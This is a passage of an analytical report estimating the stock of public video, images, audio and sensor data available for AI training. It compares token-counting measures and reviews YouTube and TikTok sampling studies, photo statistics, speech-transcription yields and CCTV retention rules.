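The Cosmos models cannot have trained on 9,000 trillion tokens. The smallest has 4 billion parameters, so by the usual formula, training it on that many tokens would take 6 × 4 billion × 9,000 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. NVIDIA trained the whole family on 10,000 H100 chips over three months. Each H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision NVIDIA mostly used, so even at full speed the cluster could have done only about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a third of what that one model would have needed. NVIDIA also selected only about 100 million clips of at most a minute each for training, which add up to no more than a twelfth of the 20 million hours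 it collected.

The token count for Cosmos 3, the next major version, supports this reading. NVIDIA says it trained the model on 20 trillion tokens, including nearly a billion images and 400 million videos, as Axios reported in *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026). That is 1/450 of the earlier count, even though there are four times as many videos as there were clips selected for the first models. It leaves at most 50,000 tokens per video, about what five seconds of 720p footage took in the first Cosmos models. NVIDIA probably counted only the tokens the model processed for Cosmos 3, whereas the earlier count covered the whole archive.

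The other measures give totals between and below these two:

| Measure | Text tokens per second | 20 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, if someone talks throughout | 3 | 0.2 trillion |
| Epoch AI's central value | 22 | 1.6 trillion |
| Top of Epoch AI's range | 290 | 21 trillion |
| *Cosmos 3*, one frame a second | 880 | 63 trillion |
| First Cosmos models, 24 frames a second | 10,560 | 760 trillion |
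| File size, at 1 gigabyte an hour | 69,000 | 5,000 trillion |
| NVIDIA's published count | 125,000 | 9,000 trillion |

NVIDIA's token count is within a factor of two of the file size, so it has the same weakness when used to measure learning. Comparing it with the roughly 15 trillion tokens of a text dataset is in effect comparing the file size of video with the number of words in text.

### How few tokens a frame can take

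If a model does just as well with a small fraction of the usual tokens, the rest were mostly redundant, and the usual count overstates how much information the video contains. Xiao and colleagues tested this by discarding 15 of every 16 visual tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared many ways of choosing which tokens to keep, and one of the better ones repeatedly picks the token that differs most from those already chosen.

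| Task | Score with all tokens | With 1 in 16, no retraining | With 1 in 16, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about a video | 60.2 | 54.4 | 58.6 |
| Finding when an event happens | 33.8 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| Describing a video in detail | 44.7 | 41.6 | 44.2 |

After retraining, the model lost only a point or two on each task. Without retraining, its ability to locate an event in time suffered most. Simpler methods did even worse on that task; keeping tokens at fixed intervals, for example, cut the score to 17.3. Averaging neighbouring tokens within each frame cut the score on multiple-choice questions to 18.0 before retraining, but only to 58.2 after it.

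Zhang and colleagues went further and compressed each frame to a single token. They started from the 16 tokens per frame of VideoChat-Flash and removed a few at a time as the data passed through the layers of the language model. With L layers, the number left at layer ℓ is:

N(ℓ) = ⌈7.5 × cos(πℓ/L) + 8.5⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The formula gives one token per frame only at the last layer, and the average over all layers is about nine. The saving in computation is therefore closer to half than to the fifteen-sixteenths that "one token per frame" suggests. The model can also move information from the tokens it is about to drop into the ones it keeps.

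On a test with videos averaging over an hour, the uncompressed model answered 41.8% of questions correctly from 1,024 frames. Gradual compression without training lowered this to 39.7%, while training the model to compress raised it to 44.3%. Some of that gain could come from the extra training, but results from a second model suggest that not all of it does. Fine-tuning alone raised that model's score from 40.6% to 41.4%, while fine-tuning with the full method, which also selects frames, raised it to 43.1%.

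The frame selection keeps only the frames most relevant to the question, which raised the first model's best score to 46.2%. This works when the question is already known, but a developer assembling a training set doesn't know which frames will matter for future questions.

Both experiments suggest that a few tokens per frame are enough for many questions about what happens in a video, so Epoch AI's figure of 22 looks reasonable for this purpose at around one frame a second. The tests are less informative about fine detail, such as small print or the exact movement of a hand. Using fewer tokens per frame also doesn't necessarily reduce the tokens per second of video, because developers can process more frames instead. Zhang and colleagues processed two to four times as many.

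### Which measure to use

Training compute depends on the number of tokens the model processes, with no adjustment for the codebook, because the formula C ≈ 6ND does not include the number of bits per token. Yu and colleagues' 32 tokens therefore take as much compute as 32 text tokens, even if they hold only as much information as 22. For a model with 10 billion parameters, training on a second of video takes about 10^12 FLOP at 16 tokens and over 6 × 10^14 FLOP at 10,560. Running the encoder takes additional compute.

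Bytes are the right unit for measuring disk space and network traffic. NVIDIA's collection would fill about 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes) if each hour of video took up 1 gigabyte, or 45 petabytes at the higher video quality that Thompson assumed.

The ideal unit of learning value would be the number of text tokens that would improve a model by the same amount. None of the measures gives this directly. Counting tokens has a particular problem, because a language model learns from text by predicting every token, while a model that learns to describe videos usually predicts only the words of the description and receives the visual tokens as input. Ten thousand visual tokens that a model never has to predict may teach it less than a short paragraph of text.

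Until training experiments give a better answer, 20 to 30 tokens a second is a sensible middle value for estimating the stock of video. The agreement between Epoch AI's 22 and the 30 of Villalobos and colleagues is weaker support than it seems, because both figures are roughly the middle of the same wide uncertainty. The 30 was a midpoint between widely spread estimates, and the geometric mean of Epoch AI's range is 24. The true value could easily be ten times higher or lower, depending on the model's purpose. Three tokens a second is probably closer for training a chatbot on what people say in videos, while several hundred seems more plausible for training a robot to predict how objects move.

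## How much public video is there?

YouTube holds roughly 9 trillion seconds of public video, or about 280,000 years of footage. TikTok probably adds about twice as much footage each year as YouTube does, though its total is less certain. Including other large platforms, the public stock is likely between 15 trillion and 40 trillion seconds. That is more than the 10 trillion Epoch AI assumed in August 2024, but far less than the 135 trillion implied by its June 2024 appendix.

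YouTube did not announce how many videos it had until April 2025. Most of what outsiders know about its size comes from researchers who try random video addresses and count how many lead to a video.

### Guessing YouTube addresses

Every YouTube video has an address that ends in an 11-character code. As Zuckerman, in *How big is YouTube?*, explains, each of the first ten characters can take 64 values and the last can take only 16. The number of possible codes is therefore:

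64^10 × 16 = 2^64 ≈ 18.4 quintillion

The codes appear to be purely random, so the share of guesses that lead to a video is also the share of all codes in use. Zuckerman compares this to dialling random telephone numbers. If an area code has 10 million possible numbers and one call in 100 connects, it has about 100,000 working phones. For YouTube:

number of videos ≈ 2^64 × share of guesses that find a video

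Almost every guessed code fails because, with 13 billion videos, only about one code in 1.4 billion is in use. Zuckerman's colleagues found shortcuts. One is that YouTube's search engine ignores capitalization, so a single search can test many codes at once. Each search covered about 32,000 codes, and roughly one search in 50,000 found a video. Those rounded numbers imply about 11.5 billion videos.

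*Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes YouTube using a sample of about 10,000 videos, which took months to find even with the shortcuts. That sample is large enough to estimate how many videos YouTube has, because chance alone would move the estimate by only about 2% in either direction.

The group now uses a faster method that other researchers proposed in 2011. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a video's code contains a hyphen, YouTube's search engine also indexes the part before the hyphen. Searching for a few characters followed by a hyphen therefore brings up any video whose code begins that way. A full sample takes a few hours. The method can find only videos with a hyphen in the code, and some researchers had doubted that these were typical, but the group compared them with a sample from its slower method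 and found the two similar enough.

The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) puts the number of videos on YouTube at about 10 billion by one method and over 13 billion by the other. The difference is probably mostly due to when the data was collected. The group collected the data for its first paper in 2022, and Zuckerman estimates that people posted over 4 billion videos in 2023.

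A better test came in April 2025, when YouTube marked its twentieth birthday by announcing "over 20 billion uploaded videos". *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026) reports that the researchers ran their scripts again the next day and got 19.4 billion, which is strong evidence that their method works. The method counts only public videos, and YouTube did not say whether its own figure includes private or deleted ones, so the researchers' count should be slightly lower.

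A separate approach, based on counting channels, gives a minimum for the number of YouTube videos but can't settle the total. *TUBE-CENSUS* (Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco, 2026) searched the Internet Archive's saved copies of web pages and found more than 106 million YouTube channels. It checked 34,000 of them in October 2025 and found a weighted average of 46.3 videos per channel, which implies 4.4–5.3 billion videos. It estimated that these were 30–36% of all videos on YouTube, using older estimates of the total. They would be 15–18% of the 29 billion reported for the end of 2025.

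### Why the count doubled but the footage did not

Zuckerman and McGrady estimate that YouTube had 15 billion public videos in mid-2024, with a mean length of 558 seconds. That comes to 8.4 trillion seconds of footage, or 265,000 years, which is close to what Epoch AI assumed for YouTube in August 2024.

The research firm Omdia has since published a much higher count. According to the Cyprus Mail (2026), Omdia found 29 billion videos at the end of December 2025, totaling 280,000 years of footage. That is 8.8 trillion seconds, which averages only 305 seconds per video.

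| Date | Estimate by | Public videos | Average length | Total footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Zuckerman | 13.3 billion | – | – |
| Mid-2024 | Zuckerman and McGrady | 15 billion | 558 seconds | 8.4 trillion seconds |
| April 2025 | Zuckerman and McGrady | 19.4 billion | – | – |
| December 2025 | Omdia | 29 billion | 305 seconds | 8.8 trillion seconds |

Between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, the number of videos nearly doubled while total footage grew by about 6%. The obvious explanation is Shorts, YouTube's format for brief vertical clips, which Omdia says make up over 90% of new uploads. Zuckerman and McGrady's samples also show short videos spreading, with Hindi videos newer, shorter and growing faster in number than those in the other languages they studied. They attribute this partly to TikTok's popularity in India and its later ban.

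But Shorts cannot explain all of it. The extra 14 billion videos add only 15,000 years of footage, an average of 34 seconds each. If nine in ten were 15-second Shorts, the rest would have to average about three and a half minutes. In 2024, the average YouTube video, Shorts included, was over nine minutes long. Ordinary videos would have had to become much shorter in 18 months, or people would have had to delete many long ones.

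YouTube's own figures suggest that uploads are longer. YouTube says people upload over 20 million videos a day. The usual figure for footage is 500 hours a minute, or 720,000 hours a day, which is about 130 seconds per upload. If nine in ten uploads are again Shorts of 15 seconds, the others would average 19 minutes, which is more believable. At 500 hours a minute, YouTube would have gained 1.4 trillion seconds of video in those 18 months, three times the increase between the two estimates. The total at the end of 2025 would then be close to 9.8 trillion seconds, minus whatever people had deleted or made private.

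Much of the discrepancy could come from sampling, because a few very long recordings have a big effect on an average. One 12-hour livestream in a sample of 10,000 videos raises the mean by more than four seconds, which adds 65 billion seconds to the total across 15 billion videos. Eight more or eight fewer such recordings in the sample could create or hide the entire apparent growth of 0.47 trillion seconds. The estimate of total duration is therefore less precise than the estimate of the number of videos, even though both come from the same sample.

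Estimates of the total also differ by source. Adding YouTube's figure of 20 million uploads a day to the 19.4 billion videos counted in April 2025 gives 24.4 billion by the end of December, well short of Omdia's 29 billion. People would have had to upload about 38 million videos a day to reach Omdia's total, nearly twice YouTube's figure.

Another of Omdia's numbers suggests that only some of the 14 billion extra videos are real growth. As printed, a quarter of the videos uploaded in 2025 appeared in the first ten months, which would mean that three quarters appeared in November and December. Omdia probably meant that a quarter of all the videos on YouTube were uploaded in those ten months. That would be about 24 million a day, close to YouTube's own rate, and would raise the count from 19.4 billion to about 25.4 billion. Roughly 10 billion of the extra videos therefore look like real growth,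 and the other 4 billion like a difference in method. Omdia publicly calls its method an "innovative sampling methodology" and sells the details to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it counts the same things as the university researchers.

None of this matters much for the amount of training data, which depends on the total length of the footage, not the number of files. Estimates of that length range from 8.4 trillion to 9.8 trillion seconds, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about how many tokens to count per second.

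### How fast YouTube grows

Tubefilter's *More Than 500 Hours Of Content Are Now Being Uploaded To YouTube* (2019) reported the figure of 500 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute from the company's press events in May 2019, four years after the company had given a figure of 400 hours. Digiday's *As YouTube turns 20, here are the numbers you need to know* (2025) still used the 500-hour figure. The number of videos posted each year has risen sharply, so the true rate may now be far higher.

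The size of the stock is a reason to doubt that the upload rate has doubled since 2019. At 400 hours a minute from mid-2015 and 500 hours from May 2019, people would have uploaded about 9.1 trillion seconds by the end of 2025. That exceeds Omdia's total for the whole platform, even though it leaves out YouTube's first ten years. Private and deleted uploads could explain the difference, but if the rate had doubled, a large part of what people upload would have to be missing from public view. Roughly 500 hours a minute, or 0.95 trillion seconds a year, still seems a fair estimate for footage that becomes public and stays public.

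### TikTok

TikTok's official tools for researchers do not give a reliable sample. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit in which over 55% of the videos returned by the tools' random-video option had been posted on a Saturday. Outsiders therefore guess video addresses on TikTok too, though the codes in them work differently.

A TikTok code is a 19-digit number. In binary it has 64 digits, and the first 32 record the post's creation time to the second. Parts of the other 32 hardly vary, so a researcher can choose a second and try the plausible endings for it. Zheng and colleagues pick seconds at random from TikTok's whole history and test tens of thousands of endings for each. Collecting a sample this way takes months.

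*Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) used the time stamps to collect more than 99% of the posts from one full hour, and from one minute in every hour of a day. From these it estimated that people made 269 million posts that day. The 24 sampled minutes, a sixtieth of the day, would have contained about 4.5 million of them. Sampling every hour matters because activity changes as different parts of the world wake up, so multiplying a single hour's posts by 24 could give a badly wrong total.

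At that rate, TikTok would gain about 98 billion posts a year, more than three times the number of videos on YouTube after twenty years. TikTok posts are much shorter, however. If the average is 20 seconds, the yearly total is:

269 million × 365 × 20 seconds ≈ 2 trillion seconds

YouTube's 500 hours a minute is a little under half of that. The 20-second average is an assumption, but TikTok gains more footage than YouTube as long as its posts average over 9.6 seconds. Photo posts contain no footage, so they lower the average. If a quarter of posts were photos, the videos would need to average about 13 seconds, which is still short for a TikTok video.

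The bigger weakness is that the estimate covers only one day. People may post more or less at other times of year, and they later delete some of what they post. One day's uploads are also a poor guide to how much video has built up over the years. TikTok has grown quickly since the late 2010s, so its early years would add far less than the measured rate of 2 trillion seconds a year. Three years at that rate, or about 6 trillion seconds, is a reasonable guess at the surviving public stock, but the true figure could easily be half or double that.

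This suggests that YouTube does not hold nearly all online video, contrary to the common assumption. It may still have the largest collection, and almost certainly has the largest collection of long videos. But one rival appears to be adding footage about twice as fast, and would match YouTube's present collection in four and a half years if nobody deleted anything.

### Other platforms, film and television

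Counts of this quality are rare. In a 2025 survey of recommendation systems quoted by Zheng and colleagues, Edelson, Haugen and McCoy wanted to compare X with several other platforms, but the only published random sample they knew of was of YouTube. TikTok's rate gives at least a sense of scale for Instagram, Facebook, Douyin, Kuaishou and Bilibili.

Douyin is TikTok's counterpart in mainland China, run by the same company, and Kuaishou is its main rival there. Instagram and Facebook have their own short-video format, Reels. If each of these four platforms held as much public footage as TikTok, together they would add about 24 trillion seconds. The amount of distinct public footage is probably smaller, because many Instagram and Facebook accounts are private and people often post the same clip on several platforms. Bilibili, a Chinese site with longer videos, is more like YouTube. If it were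 a tenth of YouTube's size, it would add 0.9 trillion seconds.

Films hardly affect the total. A million feature films of two hours each would come to 7.2 billion seconds, less than a thousandth of YouTube. Television could add more, since ten thousand channels broadcasting round the clock would produce about 0.3 trillion seconds a year, a third of YouTube's rate. But channels repeat many programmes, and broadcasters' archives are mostly not public. Some of the best material is also already on YouTube, where Omdia says professionally filmed content makes up 46% of viewing time. Film and broadcast archives would therefore add few seconds, and the reason to use them is their quality.

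By these figures, YouTube and TikTok together hold about 15 trillion seconds of video. Adding four more platforms of TikTok's size, Bilibili and a small amount of television brings the total to about 40 trillion. Epoch AI's August 2024 figure was therefore probably 1.5 to 4 times too low, and its June 2024 figure was probably too high by a similar factor or more. For the web to hold 135 trillion seconds, sites other than YouTube would need to hold as much footage as TikTok gains in 64 years.

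### What the footage is worth in tokens

Continuous speech produces roughly 2 tokens a second. At that rate, all of YouTube would come to about 18 trillion tokens, half the size of the dataset Alibaba used for Qwen3. Only 28% of videos are in English, according to Zuckerman and McGrady, and more than half of all videos have no caption data, so a developer would have to transcribe them.

At Epoch AI's central rate of 22 tokens a second, YouTube has about 190 trillion tokens of video, well below the 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web. Video would match text at about 23 trillion seconds, which is within the range for all public platforms. Whether there is more video than text at this rate therefore depends on Instagram, Facebook and the Chinese platforms, where the evidence is weakest. All the values in the table are for raw stock, which includes copies, footage that almost nobody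 has watched, AI-generated clips and videos that developers may have no right or practical means to use.

| Public video | Seconds | At 2 tokens a second | At 22 tokens a second | At 290 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, end of 2025 | 8.8 trillion | 18 trillion | 190 trillion | 2,600 trillion |
| One year of YouTube uploads, at 500 hours a minute | 0.95 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 21 trillion | 270 trillion |
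| One year of TikTok posts, at 20 seconds each | 2 trillion | 4 trillion | 43 trillion | 570 trillion |
| All platforms, low estimate | 15 trillion | 30 trillion | 330 trillion | 4,400 trillion |
| All platforms, high estimate | 40 trillion | 80 trillion | 880 trillion | 11,600 trillion |

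## How many images and how much audio are there?

People take about 2 trillion photographs a year and keep roughly half of them, so about 12 trillion are now stored on phones, disks and cloud services. Very few of those are on the open web. The usual figure for images that can be found through a search engine is 136 billion. At 22 tokens each, that comes to 3 trillion text tokens, less than a tenth of the text Alibaba used for Qwen3. Public audio outside videos is also modest, at 0.5 trillion to 1 trillion seconds. Transcribing the speech in all public video and audio might yield 15 trillion to 90 trillion tokens of text.

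### Photographs taken, saved and shared

Most published photo totals come from two market researchers, Photutorial and Rise Above Research. Photutorial estimated that people took 1.9 trillion photos in 2024 and would take 2.1 trillion in 2025, according to PetaPixel's *The Number of Photos Taken in 2025* (2025). Rise Above Research expects more than 2.5 trillion a year by 2029, or over 300 per person, according to The Dead Pixels Society's *Rise Above Research estimates more than 2.5 trillion images will be taken*. Epoch AI assumed 1 trillion a year, which came from an older forecast and is about half the current rate.

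People delete many of the photos they take. Rise Above Research put the number of saved photos at nearly 9 trillion in 2022, as reported by Mylio, which sells photo-management software. Rise Above's later figures are over 11 trillion for 2024, according to Digital Imaging Reporter, and over 12 trillion for 2025. The stock therefore grows by about 1 trillion a year, half the number taken. Epoch AI's total of 10 trillion images is roughly right for saved photos, because Epoch underestimated how many photos people take each year but also assumed that nobody deletes any.

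Even 12 trillion may be too low. Photutorial's own total is 14.3 trillion. Google announced in May 2025 that Google Photos held over 9 trillion photos and videos, about 6,000 for each of its 1.5 billion monthly users. That is three quarters of 12 trillion, and one company is unlikely to hold so large a share of the world's photos, especially as many iPhone owners use Apple's service instead. Backup copies explain part of the mismatch. In 2022, Rise Above Research counted about 16 trillion files including backups, or 1.8 for each distinct photo. At that ratio, 12 trillion photos would make about 21 trillion files, and Google would hold a little over 40% of them.

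Estimates of how many pictures people share are much worse. Lapse of the Shutter, a photography website, gives 3.2 billion a day for 2024, while Expert Market Research gives nearly 14 billion. The lower number matches the 2015 count that Villalobos and colleagues used in their first paper, so it is probably nine years out of date. Evans estimated in *How many pictures?* that people would share at least 2 trillion photos in 2015, or 5.5 billion a day, so the lower number may have been too low even then.

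The higher number comes to 5.1 trillion images shared a year, more than twice as many as people take. People forward the same picture repeatedly and send screenshots and jokes. If they share each picture 5 to 15 times, as Villalobos and colleagues assumed, that leaves 0.3 trillion to 1 trillion distinct images a year. Many of these are in private messages, since WhatsApp is the largest channel in Lapse of the Shutter's figures.

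Facebook and Instagram are a better guide to how many photos are posted publicly. Lapse of the Shutter estimates that people upload 825 million photos a day to Facebook and 275 million to Instagram. At that rate, the total would be about 4 trillion over ten years. That figure includes private accounts and duplicates but leaves out other platforms.

### Images on the open web

The figure of 136 billion images in Google's index is weakly sourced. PetaPixel gives it as current in 2025, but Expert Market Research had projected the same number for 2023. It would also mean only about one image for every two indexed web pages.

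A team at Google DeepMind has collected nearly that many. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) describe WebLI-100B, a set of 100 billion images from public web pages, each paired with the page's title and the image's description, in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They say that Common Crawl, with its 250 billion pages, could supply even more. The open web could therefore plausibly hold several hundred billion images, though even 500 billion would amount to only 11 trillion tokens at Epoch AI's central rate.

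A growing share of new images is synthetic. Google's watermarking tool had marked over 100 billion AI-made images and videos by May 2026, according to Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each*. That is about three quarters of the number in the index, though most of the marked files may never appear on a public page.

| Images | Number | At 2 tokens each | At 22 tokens each | At 290 tokens each |
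|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebLI-100B | 100 billion | 0.2 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 29 trillion |
| Google Images index | 136 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3 trillion | 39 trillion |
| Taken in 2025 | 2.1 trillion | 4 trillion | 46 trillion | 610 trillion |
| Ten years of Facebook and Instagram posts | 4 trillion | 8 trillion | 88 trillion | 1,160 trillion |
| Saved worldwide | 12 trillion | 24 trillion | 260 trillion | 3,500 trillion |

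Almost all of the 220 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in the published totals for images therefore come from photos that are not on the open web. Without private photos, images could add a large amount only if developers collected them from social media or if each image were worth several hundred tokens.

### What a tenfold increase in images achieved

Before WebLI-100B, the largest reported collections had about 10 billion images, and the largest public one, LAION-5B, had 5 billion. Wang and colleagues built WebLI-100B to find out whether adding more images still helped.

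The researchers trained models to match each image with its text, using either the full 100 billion pairs or random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion. Every model saw 100 billion examples in total, which meant 100 passes through the smallest set, ten through the middle one or one through the full set. The computation was the same for each set, and only the variety of the images differed. The table gives error rates for the largest model, which had about 600 million parameters.

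| Test | 1 billion images | 10 billion images | 100 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the main object in a photo (ImageNet) | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding the right caption for a photo (COCO) | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Identifying bird species from ten examples each | 41.6% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| Telling where a photo of a household comes from (Dollar Street) | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

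Across the standard tests, training on 100 billion images instead of 10 billion made no more difference than chance would produce (p = 0.9). Tests that use photos from many parts of the world showed a clear gain (p = 0.002). The model also improved more in languages that are rare online than in common ones. Telugu, for example, makes up 0.036% of the data, so the full set has about 36 million Telugu examples and the 10 billion sample has 3.6 million.

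More images mainly helped with things that are rare in the smaller sets. Bird species may be another example, although they are part of the standard tests. A set of 10 billion images already contains millions of dogs and cars, so training on new ones helps little more than repeating the old ones.

In the same study, ten passes through 10 billion images worked about as well as one pass through 100 billion for recognising common objects, but 100 passes through 1 billion was clearly worse. Images may therefore be reusable beyond the factor of five that Villalobos and colleagues allowed for text, at least for this task.

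Larger models might benefit more from new images. Wang and colleagues doubt that model size was the limit, because the same models kept improving on rare subjects. That shows the models could still learn more, but a much larger one might also pick up finer details of common scenes.

In the test most relevant to language models, the team attached its image encoders to PaliGemma, which answers questions about pictures in text. With the encoder fixed, the average score was 73.6 after training on 1 billion images, 72.7 after 10 billion and 73.9 after 100 billion. The drop at 10 billion suggests that differences of this size are noise, so a hundred times more images brought no reliable improvement.

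### Public audio

Epoch AI estimates that there are 0.5 trillion to 1 trillion seconds of public audio. Podcasts and songs account for about 0.37 trillion seconds of this. The rest is an allowance for other recordings, including speech, which Epoch AI does not list separately.

Links on web pages provide an independent check. Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *LAION-Audio-XL*, searched Common Crawl's archives from 2021 to 2025 and found 3.3 billion links to audio files, of which about 423 million were distinct. The paper does not give the files' total length. If every file lasted four minutes, like a song, the total would be 0.1 trillion seconds, and if every file lasted 40 minutes, like a podcast, it would be 1 trillion. Many of the files are probably podcasts, so the two counts overlap, but they are roughly the same size.

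Epoch AI counts just under 100 tokens per second of audio, which gives its total of 50 to 100 trillion tokens. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) uses almost the same rate, 100 tokens per second, because its tokenizer divides each second into 12.5 steps and describes each step with eight codebook entries.

A model needs that many tokens only if it has to reproduce the sound. In *MiMo-Audio* (2025), the phone maker Xiaomi compares its speech tokenizer with several others. Xiaomi's uses 1,550 bits a second, equal to 97 text tokens of 16 bits. The tokenizer of another model, GLM-4-Voice, uses only 175 bits a second, or 11 text tokens, but loses most of the speaker's voice. In English, the similarity between the original and rebuilt voices was 0.12, compared with 0.85 for Xiaomi's.

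The main network in Xiaomi's model also processes far fewer than 97 tokens a second, because a smaller network first packs 32 codebook entries into each position, leaving 6.25 positions a second. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses the same rate.

| Measure | Tokens per second | All public audio |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken words only | 2–3 | 1–3 trillion |
| Positions in *MiMo-Audio* and Qwen3.5-Omni | 6.25 | 3–6 trillion |
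| GLM-4-Voice, by bits | 11 | 5.5–11 trillion |
| Epoch AI | Just under 100 | 50–100 trillion |

The lower rates better suit a chatbot that needs the content of speech, and they make audio a minor source. The higher rate is easier to justify for a voice assistant, because tone and accent matter.

Experiments with sound suggest that more audio still helps. Wijngaard and colleagues trained models to match recordings with descriptions. For a model with 153 million parameters, each doubling of the examples seen, from 1 million to about 1 billion, raised the average score by 2.2 points. Scores on speech and music were still rising at the end of that range, while scores on other sounds had levelled off. The largest runs repeated examples, since the dataset has only 365 million.

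They also found that the best number of examples grows faster with compute than it does for text. With 100 times as much compute, the best number of examples would be about 15 times as large, compared with 10 times under the square-root rule for text. They regard this result as only indicative because it is based on five small models.

### Private recordings

In its estimate of private audio, Epoch AI undercounts WhatsApp voice messages by a factor of 365. Epoch AI assumes that users send 7 billion a year, lasting 0.1 trillion to 1 trillion seconds in total, but Meta's *New Voice Message Features on WhatsApp* (2022) gives 7 billion as the number sent each day. The yearly total should be between 37 trillion and 365 trillion seconds.

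Those figures imply an average message of 14 to 143 seconds, which may be too long. Even at five seconds each, a year of messages would last 12.8 trillion seconds, more than all the public footage on YouTube. Their transcripts would contain about 26 trillion to 38 trillion tokens. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta cannot simply transcribe the recordings from its servers.

AI-generated audio is also growing quickly. Neowin reports that Google has watermarked over 60,000 years of it, or 1.9 trillion seconds. That is about twice the upper end of Epoch AI's range for all public audio, although much of the watermarked audio was probably never published.

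### Turning speech into text

Transcription avoids the problem of choosing a conversion rate, because it produces ordinary text. The most it could yield is:

seconds of recording × share containing speech × 2 to 3 tokens a second

Public video totals 15 trillion to 40 trillion seconds. The best available figure for the share containing speech comes from Wijngaard and colleagues, who classified 75% of the clips in their collection as speech after removing duplicates. Most of those clips came from YouTube videos released under open licences. TikTok probably has less speech and more music, so half is a reasonable low estimate.

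| Source | Seconds | Share with speech | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 8.8 trillion | 75% | 13–20 trillion |
| All public video, low estimate | 15 trillion | 50% | 15 trillion at 2 a second |
| All public video, high estimate | 40 trillion | 75% | 90 trillion at 3 a second |
| Podcasts in the Podcast Index | 0.34 trillion | 100% | 0.7–1 trillion |

Even the highest of these estimates is less than a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web. The estimates also cover all languages and speech of any quality, including people chatting over video games. Some of the speech already exists as text, since people read from scripts and publishers sell audiobooks of printed books.

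A single year of podcasts would yield very little data. Epoch AI's calculation, once corrected, gives 54 billion tokens if episodes last ten minutes. With the 40-minute episodes Epoch AI assumes elsewhere, the total is 216 billion.

### How much speech developers have collected

The largest speech datasets grew more than tenfold in a few years. According to *ConvexLLM* (2026), OpenAI trained the third version of its transcription model Whisper on 1 million hours of roughly labelled audio and 4 million hours of machine-labelled audio. The same paper lists about 13 million hours for Kimi-Audio, a 2025 model. *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) describes a dataset of tens of millions of hours, and Xiaomi used over 100 million hours for MiMo-Audio.

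A hundred million hours is 360 billion seconds, slightly more than the total length of all the podcasts in Epoch AI's count. Xiaomi probably took much of this audio from videos, unless public audio is more plentiful than Epoch AI thought. Alibaba used over 100 million hours of audio and video for Qwen3.5-Omni. It trained the part of the model that processes audio on 40 million hours with machine-generated transcripts.

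Open collections are far smaller. LAION-Audio-XL has 1.39 million hours of audio, and 45% of its clips are speech. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) reports 8.03 million hours gathered from the web, or 361 billion speech tokens at 12.5 tokens per second. Transcribed, the same speech would come to between 58 billion and 87 billion text tokens.

| Collection | Hours | Text if someone speaks throughout |
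|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-Audio* | Over 100 million | 720–1,080 billion tokens |
| Qwen3.5-Omni, transcribed audio | 40 million | 290–430 billion tokens |
| Kimi-Audio | About 13 million | 94–140 billion tokens |
| *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* | 8.03 million | 58–87 billion tokens |
| Whisper, third version | 5 million | 36–54 billion tokens |

Xiaomi's collection would therefore supply about 3% as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen3. These developers wanted models that could listen and speak, and they used transcripts mostly to teach that skill rather than to add more training text.

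*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a dataset of openly licensed writing, did add transcripts. It used Whisper to transcribe 1.1 million videos from more than 2,000 hand-picked YouTube channels, including lectures, tutorials and interviews. The 470,000 hours of footage would produce at most about 5 billion tokens. Wijngaard and colleagues found 32.66 million openly licensed videos on YouTube, so a less selective project could have transcribed about 30 times as many. If those 32.66 million videos were of YouTube's average length in 2024, they would yield around 50 billion tokens, or about 0.01% of the text on the indexed web.

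## How much sensor and scientific instrument data is there?

The world's surveillance cameras record roughly 1,000 times as much video in a year as all the public video online, but their operators erase most of it within about a month. Astronomy and genomics produce the equivalent of about 10^18 text tokens a year, some 2,000 times the text on the indexed web, but most of this is repetition. Without near-copies, the world's biological sequences come to only tens of trillions of tokens. Any estimate of sensor data therefore depends on how much people keep and how much of that is new.

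### What surveillance cameras record

Market researchers disagree about the number of cameras. Security Today's *Study* (2019) reported an estimate by the firm IHS Markit that 770 million were in place, 54% of them in China, and that the total would pass 1 billion by 2021. ABI Research's *Commercial Video Analytics Market Sizing and Expectations* puts the number at 765 million in 2022, slightly fewer than IHS Markit had counted three years earlier. Either the two firms count different things or the boom arrived late. ABI Research expects growth of 6% a year, to 1.2 billion in 2030, which would make about 970 million in 2026. With a round billion, the most they could record is:

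1 billion cameras × 31.5 million seconds a year ≈ 3.2 × 10^16 seconds

At 22 tokens a second, that is worth about 690,000 trillion text tokens.

The maximum for surveillance cameras is about a sixth of the 2 × 10^17 seconds a year that Villalobos and colleagues calculated for all the image sensors made in 2020. But most of those sensors went into phones, whose cameras are off most of the day. The surveillance figure is closer to the amount actually recorded, because many of these cameras run day and night. It is still too high, since some record only when they detect motion.

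### What their operators keep

Rules on storing CCTV footage differ between countries, but a month is a common limit. In Wales, Carmarthenshire County Council stores footage for 30 days and then overwrites it, according to its *Corporate CCTV Policy* (2026). The stricter *Principle of storage limitation*, from Luxembourg's data protection regulator (CNPD), normally allows up to eight days, or 30 in exceptional cases. It treats longer storage as generally disproportionate unless the footage shows an incident or a crime.

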